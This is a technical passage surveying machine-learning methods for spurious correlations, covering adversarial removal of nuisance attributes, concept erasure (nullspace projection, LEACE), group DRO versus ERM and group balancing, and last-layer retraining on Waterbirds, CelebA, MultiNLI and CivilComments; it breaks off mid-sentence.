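The two methods differ by about a point or less on the unaltered benchmarks, so the better one helps mainly when the data shifts within a group. How much it helps depends on the shift, and the researchers chose these shifts themselves. Even the better method lost 18 points when the blond men wore glasses, a change that leaves every group label in CelebA correct.

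## How does adversarial removal use nuisance labels?

A nuisance variable is an attribute that the developer wants to keep out of a model's internal representation, such as the background of a photograph. Adversarial removal trains the model so that a second network can't predict this variable from the representation. Group DRO, by contrast, allows the model to represent any attribute as long as no group's loss is high.

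### The encoder, the task classifier and the adversary

The method has three parts. An encoder $\phi$ turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $r = \phi(x)$, the representation. A task classifier $h_y$ predicts the class $y$ from $r$, and an adversary $h_a$ predicts the nuisance variable $a$ from the same $r$. Training looks for a solution to

$$\min_{\phi,\,h_y}\;\max_{h_a}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ell(h_y(r_i),y_i)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ell(h_a(r_i),a_i)$$

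The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so maximising over $h_a$ makes the adversary as accurate as possible. The encoder has to keep the task loss low while making the adversary's loss high, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much the second aim counts. Without the task loss, the encoder could hide the nuisance variable perfectly by outputting the same numbers for every input, but those numbers would be useless for the task.

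Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to train all three parts at once. Write $L_y$ and $L_a$ for the two losses, $\theta_\phi$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_a$ for the parameters of the three parts, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Each step makes the updates

$$\theta_\phi \leftarrow \theta_\phi - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_\phi} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_\phi}\right), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \eta\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \eta\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_a}$$

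These are ordinary gradient steps except for the factor $-\lambda$ in the encoder's update. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary produces this factor. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ during backpropagation. Standard training software can handle the remaining computation.

Suppose that, for one of the encoder's parameters, the gradient of the task loss is −0.5 and the gradient of the adversary's loss is −2, so raising the parameter would lower both losses. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined gradient is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and the step lowers the parameter, which reduces task accuracy somewhat but makes the nuisance variable harder for the adversary to predict. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined gradient is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, and the step raises the parameter.

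A later paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), instead multiplies the gradient by −1 and puts the weight $\lambda$ on the adversary's loss. The encoder's update is the same, but a small $\lambda$ now also slows the adversary's learning.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, alternate between updating the adversary and updating everything else. An optional decoder reconstructs the input from the representation, so that the representation stays useful for other tasks. They offer no guarantee that training converges, and they report that the networks are hard to keep in balance, because the encoder's gradients become weak if the adversary is too good and carry no useful information if it is too poor. It sometimes helped to pause the adversary's updates when the adversary's accuracy exceeded 90%, and the encoder's updates when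 that accuracy fell below 60%.

### What needs a label

The two sums in the objective need not cover the same examples. Ganin and Lempitsky had class labels only for images from one domain, such as synthetic images, and wanted a classifier for another domain, such as real photographs. Their nuisance variable was the domain, which they could label for every image without extra annotation because they knew where each image came from.

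Edwards and Storkey likewise note that their method can use examples with no class label. In one application, they removed surnames printed on photographs of faces. Training required only a set of photographs with text and a separate set without, and there was no class to predict.

Group DRO can't use an example that lacks either the task label or the nuisance label. Adversarial removal can use examples with only a task label, which could matter on a dataset like CivilComments, where many comments have toxicity labels but no identity labels. Those comments could train the task classifier while the smaller, fully labelled set trained the adversary.

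Ganin and Lempitsky justify hiding the domain with an upper bound on the error in the new domain, $\varepsilon_T$, in terms of the error in the old one, $\varepsilon_S$:

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + \tfrac{1}{2}d + C$$

Here $d$ measures how different the two domains look in the representation, and a well-trained adversary gives an estimate of it. The constant $C$ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier could have on both domains. Hiding the domain reduces $d$ but does not keep $C$ small, and $C$ can grow if the representation loses information about the class along with information about the domain. The bound therefore does not guarantee accuracy on new domains, which still needs to be measured.

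### The cost of removing a correlated nuisance

An adversary that isn't given the class label cannot distinguish features of the background from other features correlated with it. On Waterbirds, the type of bird is correlated with the background, so removing all the information that predicts the background must also damage the bird classifier.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove how large the damage must be. Take two classes, 0 and 1, and an attribute $a$ with two values. For each value, let $p_a$ be the share of examples whose true class is 1, $q_a$ the share that the model assigns to class 1, and $\text{Err}_a$ the model's error rate. Then

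$$p_a - q_a = P(\text{true class 1, predicted 0}\mid a) - P(\text{true class 0, predicted 1}\mid a)$$

The two probabilities on the right add up to $\text{Err}_a$, so their difference can't exceed it, and $|p_a - q_a| \le \text{Err}_a$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; |p_1 - q_1| + |q_1 - q_0| + |q_0 - p_0| \;\le\; \text{Err}_1 + |q_1 - q_0| + \text{Err}_0$$

If the representation is independent of the attribute, so is any prediction made from it. Then $q_1 = q_0$ and the middle term vanishes, leaving

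$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |p_1 - p_0|$$

The two error rates must add up to at least the difference in class frequency, so the larger must be at least half that difference. The proof makes no assumptions about the network or its training.

In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds make up 85.2% of the birds on water (1,057 of 1,241) and 1.6% of those on land (56 of 3,554), a difference of 83.6 percentage points. A classifier whose predictions are independent of the background must output "waterbird" at the same rate on both, so its error rate on at least one of them is 41.8% or more, half the difference. A classifier that makes no errors outputs "waterbird" at the two different rates, so its predictions depend statistically on the background even if it uses no background pixels.

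If predictions must be independent of the background, the highest possible average accuracy is 78.4%. Land pictures are about three times as common as water pictures, so the most accurate classifier labels every land picture correctly and predicts "waterbird" at the same low rate on water. It therefore recognises only about 20 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water. The background-only classifier from the first section gets 95.0%.

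In the evenly split Waterbirds test set, by contrast, the class frequencies are the same on both backgrounds, so the lower bound on error is zero and the perfect recogniser satisfies the independence constraint. The loss of accuracy comes from requiring independence on skewed data. Zhao and Gordon suggest reweighting the training examples to equalise the class frequencies, but choosing the weights requires knowing both the class and the attribute of each example.

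Complete independence is rare in practice, but keeping the middle term in the proof gives a version for approximate independence, in which the two error rates sum to at least $|p_1 - p_0| - |q_1 - q_0|$. Zhao and Gordon tested this on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census where the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, with gender as the nuisance variable. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn that much, a difference of 19.7 points.

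| Weight on the adversary's loss | Average error | Sum of men's and women's error rates | Difference between the error rates | Difference in rate of positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 11.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 11.6 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 10.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 10.6 points | 3.2 points |
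| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 11.2 points | 2.8 points |

Up to a weight of 5, achieving near-independence lowered average accuracy by less than a point. The lower bound on the sum of error rates at that weight is 19.7 − 3.2 = 16.5%, well below the actual 29.5%, so most of the errors came from the difficulty of the task. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 was not worthwhile, since it narrowed the difference in positive predictions by only 0.4 points and raised average error by 3.5 points. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would have an error rate of 24.6%, not much worse than the model at a weight of 50.

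Zhao and Gordon also prove that removing the attribute can bring the two groups' error rates closer together if the best decision rule is similar for both groups. They report that the gap gradually shrank in this experiment, but the table shows a fall of only about a point, part of which was reversed at the highest weight.

### Independence within each class

The perfect bird recogniser fails the independence test only because the test mixes waterbirds and landbirds. It outputs "waterbird" for every waterbird and "landbird" for every landbird, whatever the background. Its predictions are therefore independent of the background within each class, a condition fairness researchers call equalised odds.

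Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, train for this condition with one adversary per class. On Waterbirds, one adversary would predict the background from representations of landbirds and the other from representations of waterbirds. Zhao and colleagues prove that the lower bound on the error rates vanishes when the condition holds, so independence no longer conflicts with accuracy, though it doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier.

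If predictions are independent of the background within each class, accuracy on waterbirds is the same on land as on water, and likewise for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy therefore equals the lower of the two class accuracies.

However, each adversary needs examples whose class and background are both known. Together, those two labels are the group label that group DRO uses, so the method no longer reduces the labelling needed. Minority examples are also scarce again. The waterbird adversary would have only 56 land pictures among 1,113 and could be right 95.0% of the time by always predicting "water". Zhao and colleagues avoid this by giving each attribute value equal weight in the adversary's loss. On Waterbirds, this would make one waterbird on land count as much as about 19 on water. They also weight the classes equally in the task loss.

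On Adult, their method was the only one they tested that nearly equalised the error rates of men and women, while the others left a difference of about 12 points. It also lost accuracy, which they attribute to weighting the classes equally when only a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes. They also tested on COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffend within two years, in which the two classes are about the same size. Every adversarial method lost accuracy there as $\lambda$ rose, but theirs lost the least.

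### An adversary at chance does not mean the information is gone

Developers have often taken an adversary's failure to predict the nuisance variable as evidence that the encoder has removed it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) checked this by freezing the trained encoder and training a new network, the attacker, to predict the nuisance variable from the encoder's output.

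In their main experiment, the task was to predict whether a tweet's sentiment was positive or negative. They took the sentiment labels from the tweets' emojis, which they then deleted from the text. The nuisance variable was the writer's race, approximated by an automatic label based on location and dialect. They balanced 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets by both sentiment and race, so that guessing either gave 50% accuracy and neither predicted the other. The encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and the adversary and attacker were identical small networks.

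Training on sentiment alone, without an adversary, produced a representation from which an attacker could predict race with 64.5% accuracy. With an adversary, after 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about chance, but the fresh attacker reached 56.0% on the same data. (A table in the paper gives the gap as 5 points, not 7, which would put the adversary at 51.0%.) On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. Meanwhile, sentiment accuracy dropped from 67.4% to 64.7%.

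The same thing happened when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. Attackers recovered race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%, while the adversaries' accuracy was near 50%.

A likely reason is that the adversary trains on a representation that keeps changing. The encoder only has to defeat the current adversary, and by the time the adversary has adapted, the representation has changed again. The attacker can train on a fixed representation for as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out another explanation, that removal had worked on the training tweets but failed to carry over to new ones. Attackers trained on nine tenths of the training tweets could still predict race on the remaining tenth, and they beat the adversary by a wider margin. Rare words also seem to be part of the problem. The tweets for which nearly every attacker predicted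 race correctly contained rarer words, which the encoder may have seen too seldom to learn to disguise.

Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. Using five at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but two did worse than one, and with ten the network never learned the task. When Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with sentiment, the case that matters for shortcuts, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5% with no adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Making the single adversary larger increased the leakage.

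Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same problem in biology. Their model predicts a mouse's age from its gene activity, and its adversary predicts the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the dataset. To make the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. Afterwards, logistic regression could still recover considerable information about all four attributes. Recovery mostly declined as they increased the adversary's weight, though not steadily. Logistic regression is a weak attacker, so a neural network might well have recovered more.

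Leakage shows that a representation contains information, but not that the task classifier uses it. An encoder could retain information about race that doesn't affect its sentiment predictions, which may be acceptable to a developer who cares about worst-group accuracy. But a developer who has promised that the representation reveals nothing about race can't rely on the adversary's accuracy and needs a separate test, with more examples labelled for race.

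### Removing what a linear classifier can find

Some methods avoid the contest between networks by removing only linear information. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) propose iterative nullspace projection, which works on the output of an encoder that is already trained. For an attribute with two values, it goes as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation. Call its weight vector $w$.
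2. Remove the component of every representation that lies along $w$, by replacing $r$ with $r - \frac{w^\top r}{\|w\|^2}\,w$. The classifier's score is now the same for every example.
3. Train a new linear classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does better than guessing the most common value.

Each round removes one dimension from the representation. To use the result in a network, the method keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the final linear layer on the projected representation. This avoids the instability of adversarial training. Because the projection comes before the retraining, the new final layer never receives the directions that the earlier classifiers used.

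The method is meant to stop only linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, using the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women, and a set of neutral words. A linear classifier separated the male and female words with 100% accuracy before the projection and 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The initial 100% is unsurprising because they had assigned the labels by measuring each word along the line from "she" to "he", a direction that a linear classifier can use.

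LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated training with a formula. It equalises the average representation across the values of the attribute. Equal averages are enough to defeat any linear classifier trained with a convex loss such as cross-entropy. If $\mu_a$ is the average representation for attribute value $a$, convexity gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w^\top r + b,\, a)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_a P(a)\,\ell(w^\top \mu_a + b,\, a)$$

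When the averages $\mu_a$ are all equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every example the same score, so no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best classifier of this kind.

Many transformations would equalise the averages, and LEACE uses the one that changes the representation least in mean squared distance. For a two-valued attribute, let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, let $\mu$ be the overall average, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the representation, assumed invertible. The transformation is

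$$r' \;=\; r - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Putting $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ into this formula gives the same result for both, since their difference is $\delta - \delta = 0$.

LEACE can leave information about the attribute in the representation. For example, a representation might have two coordinates, with attribute value 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and value 0 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0) for both values, so LEACE changes nothing, yet the product of the coordinates still determines the attribute. Even a linear rule, "value 1 if the coordinates add up to more than 1", is right on three of the four points. The guarantee covers loss, not accuracy, and training with cross-entropy would not find that rule because its loss is no lower than that of a constant prediction.

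### When a probe removes the wrong feature

A classifier trained to detect an attribute in a representation is usually called a probe. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar and colleagues argue that a probe can pick up features other than the one it is supposed to detect, so removing what it uses may remove the wrong features.

Waterbirds illustrates the objection. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, with no further information about the background. A probe that predicts a water background for every +1 and a land background for every −1 is right on 95.0% of the training images, compared with 74.1% for always predicting land. The encoder represents only the type of bird, but the probe's accuracy makes it look as if it represents backgrounds too. Nullspace projection would delete this number, and LEACE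 would set it to the same value for every bird. An adversary without class labels would push the encoder in the same direction. All three methods would therefore destroy the ideal bird classifier.

Training the probe within one class at a time deals with this case. Among landbirds the number is always −1, so it can't help the probe predict the background. Ravfogel and colleagues do this in their experiments on fair classification. In each round they train the linear classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class because, they say, an attribute hidden in the data as a whole may still be easy to detect within a class. Elazar and Goldberg guard against the same confusion when measuring leakage. Where race or gender correlated with the task, they trained and tested their attackers on balanced examples, so that detecting the class wouldn't help.

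These precautions answer the objection only for the class itself. A probe can still rely on another feature that correlates with the background within a class. For example, one species of landbird might, by chance in the split, appear mostly in the bamboo pictures. Both precautions also need class and attribute labels for the same examples, as group DRO does.

### An adversary that needs no attribute labels

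MultiNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a first, the premise. The answer should depend on both sentences, but in SNLI, another dataset for this task, a model given only the hypothesis is right about 69% of the time, compared with about 34% for always giving the most common answer. Certain words in the hypothesis help predict the answer. For example, "sleeping" and "nobody" often appear in contradictions.

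Labelling this shortcut would require a list of every such word. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*. Their adversary predicts the class from the representation of the hypothesis alone, and a gradient reversal layer trains the hypothesis encoder to make that impossible. The adversary and the task classifier use the same class labels. Someone still has to know beforehand that the hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to determine the class, but this is knowledge about a part of the input instead of a named attribute.

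With this adversary, test accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.22% to 83.56%. But when Belinkov and colleagues froze the hypothesis encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, that classifier did almost as well as a model trained on hypotheses from the start. Some of the leakage came from the word embeddings, which they left fixed. A classifier trained on top of those embeddings and an untrained encoder was 63.26% accurate.

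Belinkov and colleagues also tried replacing the premise with a random one in some training examples and reversing the gradient into the hypothesis encoder for those examples. Stronger settings removed more of the bias but reduced accuracy more. Even the version that did best on the validation data had a test accuracy of only 78.30%. On a subset of SNLI filtered to exclude the known giveaways, where a less biased model ought to do better, that version fell further behind, scoring 55.60% against the ordinary model's 68.02%. They suggest that the subset may still contain biases, and mention a reviewer's alternative explanation, that the encoder had lost information in general.

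Some loss of that kind is hard to avoid with either method. By their count, all 52 SNLI hypotheses containing the word "Nobody" are contradictions. An encoder has to represent that word to compare "Nobody is doing tricks" with a premise about a man on a skateboard, but the label can then be predicted from the word alone.

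## Do these methods beat ordinary training when the shortcut is known?

Group DRO beats ERM on all four benchmarks introduced earlier, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned ERM. Simpler methods that use the same group labels often perform nearly as well. None of the comparisons in this section includes adversarial removal, so they don't show whether it would help on a dataset like Waterbirds.

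### The first comparison

The regularised runs described earlier used fixed settings. Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods after tuning each one separately. On the image datasets, they tried three strengths of L2 penalty, stopped training where worst-group validation accuracy was highest, and kept the best model. For group DRO, they also tried several values of the size adjustment $C$, but at only one penalty strength, so that its search would not be much larger than those for the other methods.

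The comparison included a third method, upweighting, which draws examples from every group equally often and then takes ordinary gradient steps. This is a form of group balancing, which means resampling, reweighting or discarding data so that all groups count equally. The group DRO algorithm draws its examples in the same way but adds adaptive group weights.

| Dataset | Average accuracy: ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO | Worst-group accuracy: ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
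|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO beats ERM by 27.7 points on Waterbirds, and upweighting alone achieves 24.3 of those points. On CelebA, group DRO beats ERM by 41.1 points, and upweighting alone achieves 35.5 of them. Most of the improvement on images therefore came from balancing the groups, and the adaptive weights added less.

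On MultiNLI, upweighting did worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it emphasised the rarest group so much that it did worse on the others. That can't be the whole explanation, because upweighting worked well on Waterbirds, where it favours the smallest group even more. It draws an example from the smallest group 62 times as often as one from the largest on Waterbirds, compared with about 44 times as often on MultiNLI.

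### A better-tuned baseline

Idrissi and colleagues made a similar comparison with a wider search and more kinds of balancing. They balanced either the classes or the groups, using either reweighting, which changes how often training draws each example, or subsampling, which discards examples until every class or group is the size of the smallest. They compared these four methods with ERM, *Just Train Twice* and group DRO. They tried 50 random settings for each method and dataset, and ran each setting five times. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

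| Method | Uses group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| *Just Train Twice* | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighted classes | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Subsampled classes | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
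| Subsampled groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2%, group DRO 81.3% and ERM 75.5%.

Reweighting the classes requires no group labels in training, and it helps on some datasets. In Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the smallest group belongs to the smaller class, so giving that class more weight also gives the group more weight. The three MultiNLI classes are almost equal in size, so reweighting them makes practically no difference.

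Subsampling the classes did badly, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that random discarding may remove most of the worst group. In the Waterbirds data, it would keep all 56 waterbirds on land, because it discards only landbirds, but it would cut the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

The two studies agree about MultiNLI and disagree sharply about the images:

| Dataset | ERM, Sagawa and colleagues | ERM, Idrissi and colleagues | Group DRO's lead, Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO's lead, Idrissi and colleagues |
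|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 85.5% | 27.7 points | 1.6 points |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 79.7% | 41.1 points | 7.2 points |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 67.6% | 11.3 points | 10.4 points |

Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds shrank by 26.1 points, 21.8 because ERM scored higher and 4.3 because group DRO scored lower.

Both studies chose their ERM models by worst-group validation accuracy, so the difference may instead come from the range of settings they tried. Sagawa and colleagues always used batches of 128 images and fixed the learning rate for each penalty strength. Idrissi and colleagues searched over learning rates and over batch sizes from 2 to 128. Their best ERM model on Waterbirds used batches of 4 and trained for 257 passes through the data, which is about 310,000 updates, compared with about 11,000 in a 300-pass run with batches of 128.

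Neither study varied the batch size on its own, so batch size is only a plausible cause. It doesn't explain the result on CelebA, where the best ERM model used batches of 128 and an L2 penalty of 0.1. Sagawa and colleagues had also tried both values.

Group DRO's Waterbirds score may have fallen simply because Idrissi and colleagues left out the size adjustment. They don't list it among the settings they searched, and it had added 5.9 points in the earlier study's runs with a strong penalty.

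Group DRO's lead of 1.6 points is smaller than the 3.4-point variation between its runs, but it probably understates the method's advantage. On Waterbirds, the five best group DRO settings had worst-group test accuracies between 86.4% and 88.2%, all higher than those of the five best ERM settings, which ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%. Because group DRO's range is narrower, a developer with less computing power for tuning would also lose less accuracy with group DRO than with ERM.

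### Why MultiNLI is different

Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI because the shortcut is mild. Only 7.1% of the pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn much more about the sentences to classify the rest. Subsampling keeps 1,521 pairs in each of the six groups, or 9,126 out of 206,175, and so discards over 95% of the data. Reweighting has a similar effect when training stops after a few passes, because the model has been trained on only some of the majority examples by then. Group DRO keeps all the data and raises a group's weight only when its loss is high, so it can discourage the shortcut without balancing the groups.

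They offer little direct evidence, just one pair of sentences about coffee cups that the group DRO model classified correctly and both balanced models got wrong. The correct answer depends on the word "remembering", and only the group DRO model seems to have responded to it. They call the example cherry-picked and offer it purely as an illustration. The conjecture does fit the results of both studies, in which balancing the groups on MultiNLI never gained more than two points over ERM.

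### Discarding data or reweighting it

Reweighting and subsampling groups give nearly the same average scores, but they behave differently as training continues. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for reweighted groups and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampled groups. This matches the earlier explanation that weights lose their effect once a network fits every example, whereas discarding examples changes what the network has to fit.

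Subsampling is also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying subsampling first.

They also argue that reweighting with early stopping is a kind of subsampling. After $k$ random draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of distinct examples drawn is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right)$$

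Reweighting resembles subsampling less than the paper suggests. Its best reweighted model on Waterbirds stopped after three passes, by which point it would have made about 3,600 draws from the 3,498 landbirds on land and seen about 64% of them. For CelebA, the paper states that a model sees 44% of the majority examples in three passes, but the formula gives 44% after one pass and about 83% after three.

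### Do labels matter more for training or for choosing a model?

Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most in the validation set, where they guide model selection, and less in training. When they chose models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, average worst-group test accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 15.6 for ordinary training (ERM) and 10.4 for group subsampling.

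Subtracting these losses from the earlier averages makes it possible to compare the two uses of the labels. Each cell gives the best method for its combination:

| | Models chosen by average accuracy | Models chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels in training | 63.1% (reweighted classes) | 76.2% (reweighted classes) |
| Group labels in training | 68.4% (subsampled groups) | 80.5% (group DRO) |

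The claim holds on these averages. Labels for model selection add 12 or 13 points, and labels for training add 4 or 5. Validation sets are also smaller (CelebA has 19,867 validation photographs and 162,770 training photographs), so each validation label adds far more.

It holds less well on individual datasets. On MultiNLI, where every method had labels for model selection, using labels in training as well added 10 points. The gain from selection labels also depends on the selection method they are compared with. Average accuracy is a particularly poor way to choose models when there is a shortcut. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst class works much better and needs no group labels. Anyone with a fully labelled training set could set aside some of those examples for validation instead of relying on average accuracy.

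The ablation also shows how much ordinary training (ERM) benefits from group labels in these comparisons. ERM averages 73.5% when Idrissi and colleagues use the labels to select models, but 57.9% when models are selected by average accuracy. Group DRO's average lead is therefore 7.0 points over ERM with group-labelled validation data, and 22.6 points over ERM without any group labels.

### Retraining only the last layer

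Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use the validation labels for training too. Their method, deep feature reweighting, is a form of last-layer retraining, which keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only its final linear classifier:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
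2. Discard the final linear layer, so that the network outputs its internal features.
3. Take a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from every group, and compute their features.
4. Fit a logistic regression from these features to the class, and use it as the new final layer.

For the balanced set, they keep every validation example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the other groups. They fit the new layer on ten such sets and average the weights. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights lets the layer ignore irrelevant features, and the strength of this penalty is the only hyperparameter they tune.

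The method can work only if ERM learns features of the bird even when its predictions depend on the background. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the same birds on plain grey backgrounds. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. Removing all the minority examples from training reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 38.4%, but accuracy on grey ones was still 94%. A network trained only on grey images did barely better, at 95.5%.

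These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may already have learned features of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed a harder object that determined the class. When the shortcut held in every training image, the networks had 0% accuracy in the worst group. For two of the three kinds of object, a logistic regression on the same networks' features still predicted the class with high accuracy. It failed on the hardest kind, photographs of cars and trucks, but worked when the shortcut held in 99% of training images instead of all of them.

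On the main benchmarks, last-layer retraining performs about as well as group DRO:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Last-layer retraining scored 74.7% on MultiNLI, nearly six points higher than Idrissi and colleagues got by subsampling the groups. Both methods balance the groups, but last-layer retraining does so only after the network has learned its features from all the training data. The result fits Idrissi and colleagues' conjecture that the harm comes from discarding data.

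The Waterbirds comparison favours the method because it refits the layer on the evenly split validation set, which should contain about 140 waterbirds on land if the classes have the same proportions as in training. Group DRO trained on 56 and used the validation set only to choose a model. Kirichenko and colleagues report that refitting the layer on reused training data works considerably less well. In response to complaints that the comparison is unfair, they argue that almost every method in this literature needs group-labelled validation data for tuning, and that anyone who has such data should also train on it.

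### Does group DRO learn better features?

If refitting only the last layer works almost as well as group DRO, group DRO may do little more than change that layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by refitting the last layer of networks trained in different ways. If a network learns more about birds through group DRO, it should still outperform an ordinarily trained network after both have their last layers refitted on the same balanced data.

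On Waterbirds the advantage disappeared. Before refitting, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. Afterwards it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO. Across their six datasets, no method that they tried for improving worst-group accuracy beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. (They could not run group DRO on one of these, a set of chest X-rays, because its training images have no group labels.)

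Refitting the last layer also failed to improve the best group DRO models, except on satellite images, where the validation data came from later years than the training data and the new layer could adapt to the change. Group DRO had evidently already learned a last layer close to the best available. When group DRO trained for too long and its worst-group accuracy fell, refitting recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the network still represented the relevant features and had only started to weight them badly. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by weighting existing features better.

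The choice of starting network mattered more for the features. Izmailov and colleagues took an image network pretrained on ImageNet and, without training it on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer to the balanced validation data. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. A larger network with more extensive pretraining reached 94% in the same way, higher than any group DRO result above. They note that its pretraining data include many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and they advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of how well a method learns features. Pretraining may also explain how Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% with 224 Waterbirds images.

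Training on the task made less difference on CelebA than on the other datasets. One network reached 88.3% without this training, compared with 92.2% for the best network trained on the CelebA photographs.

Average accuracy was useful for choosing the starting network, although it is misleading for comparing finished classifiers. Networks with higher average accuracy before refitting tended to have higher worst-group accuracy afterwards, except on the chest X-rays.

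Last-layer retraining can use only the features that reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before that point. They fit the new classifier to a selection of features from all the layers, and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. The method still leaves the network unchanged, so the results support the view that ERM learns most of the relevant features, though these may not always reach the last layer.

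### A wider benchmark

The studies so far share a few datasets, most of which researchers chose or built because they contain a strong shortcut. Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets, including medical notes and three sets of chest X-rays, and distinguished four ways in which a training set can misrepresent some groups. They treat an input as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the class, and attributes $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to write

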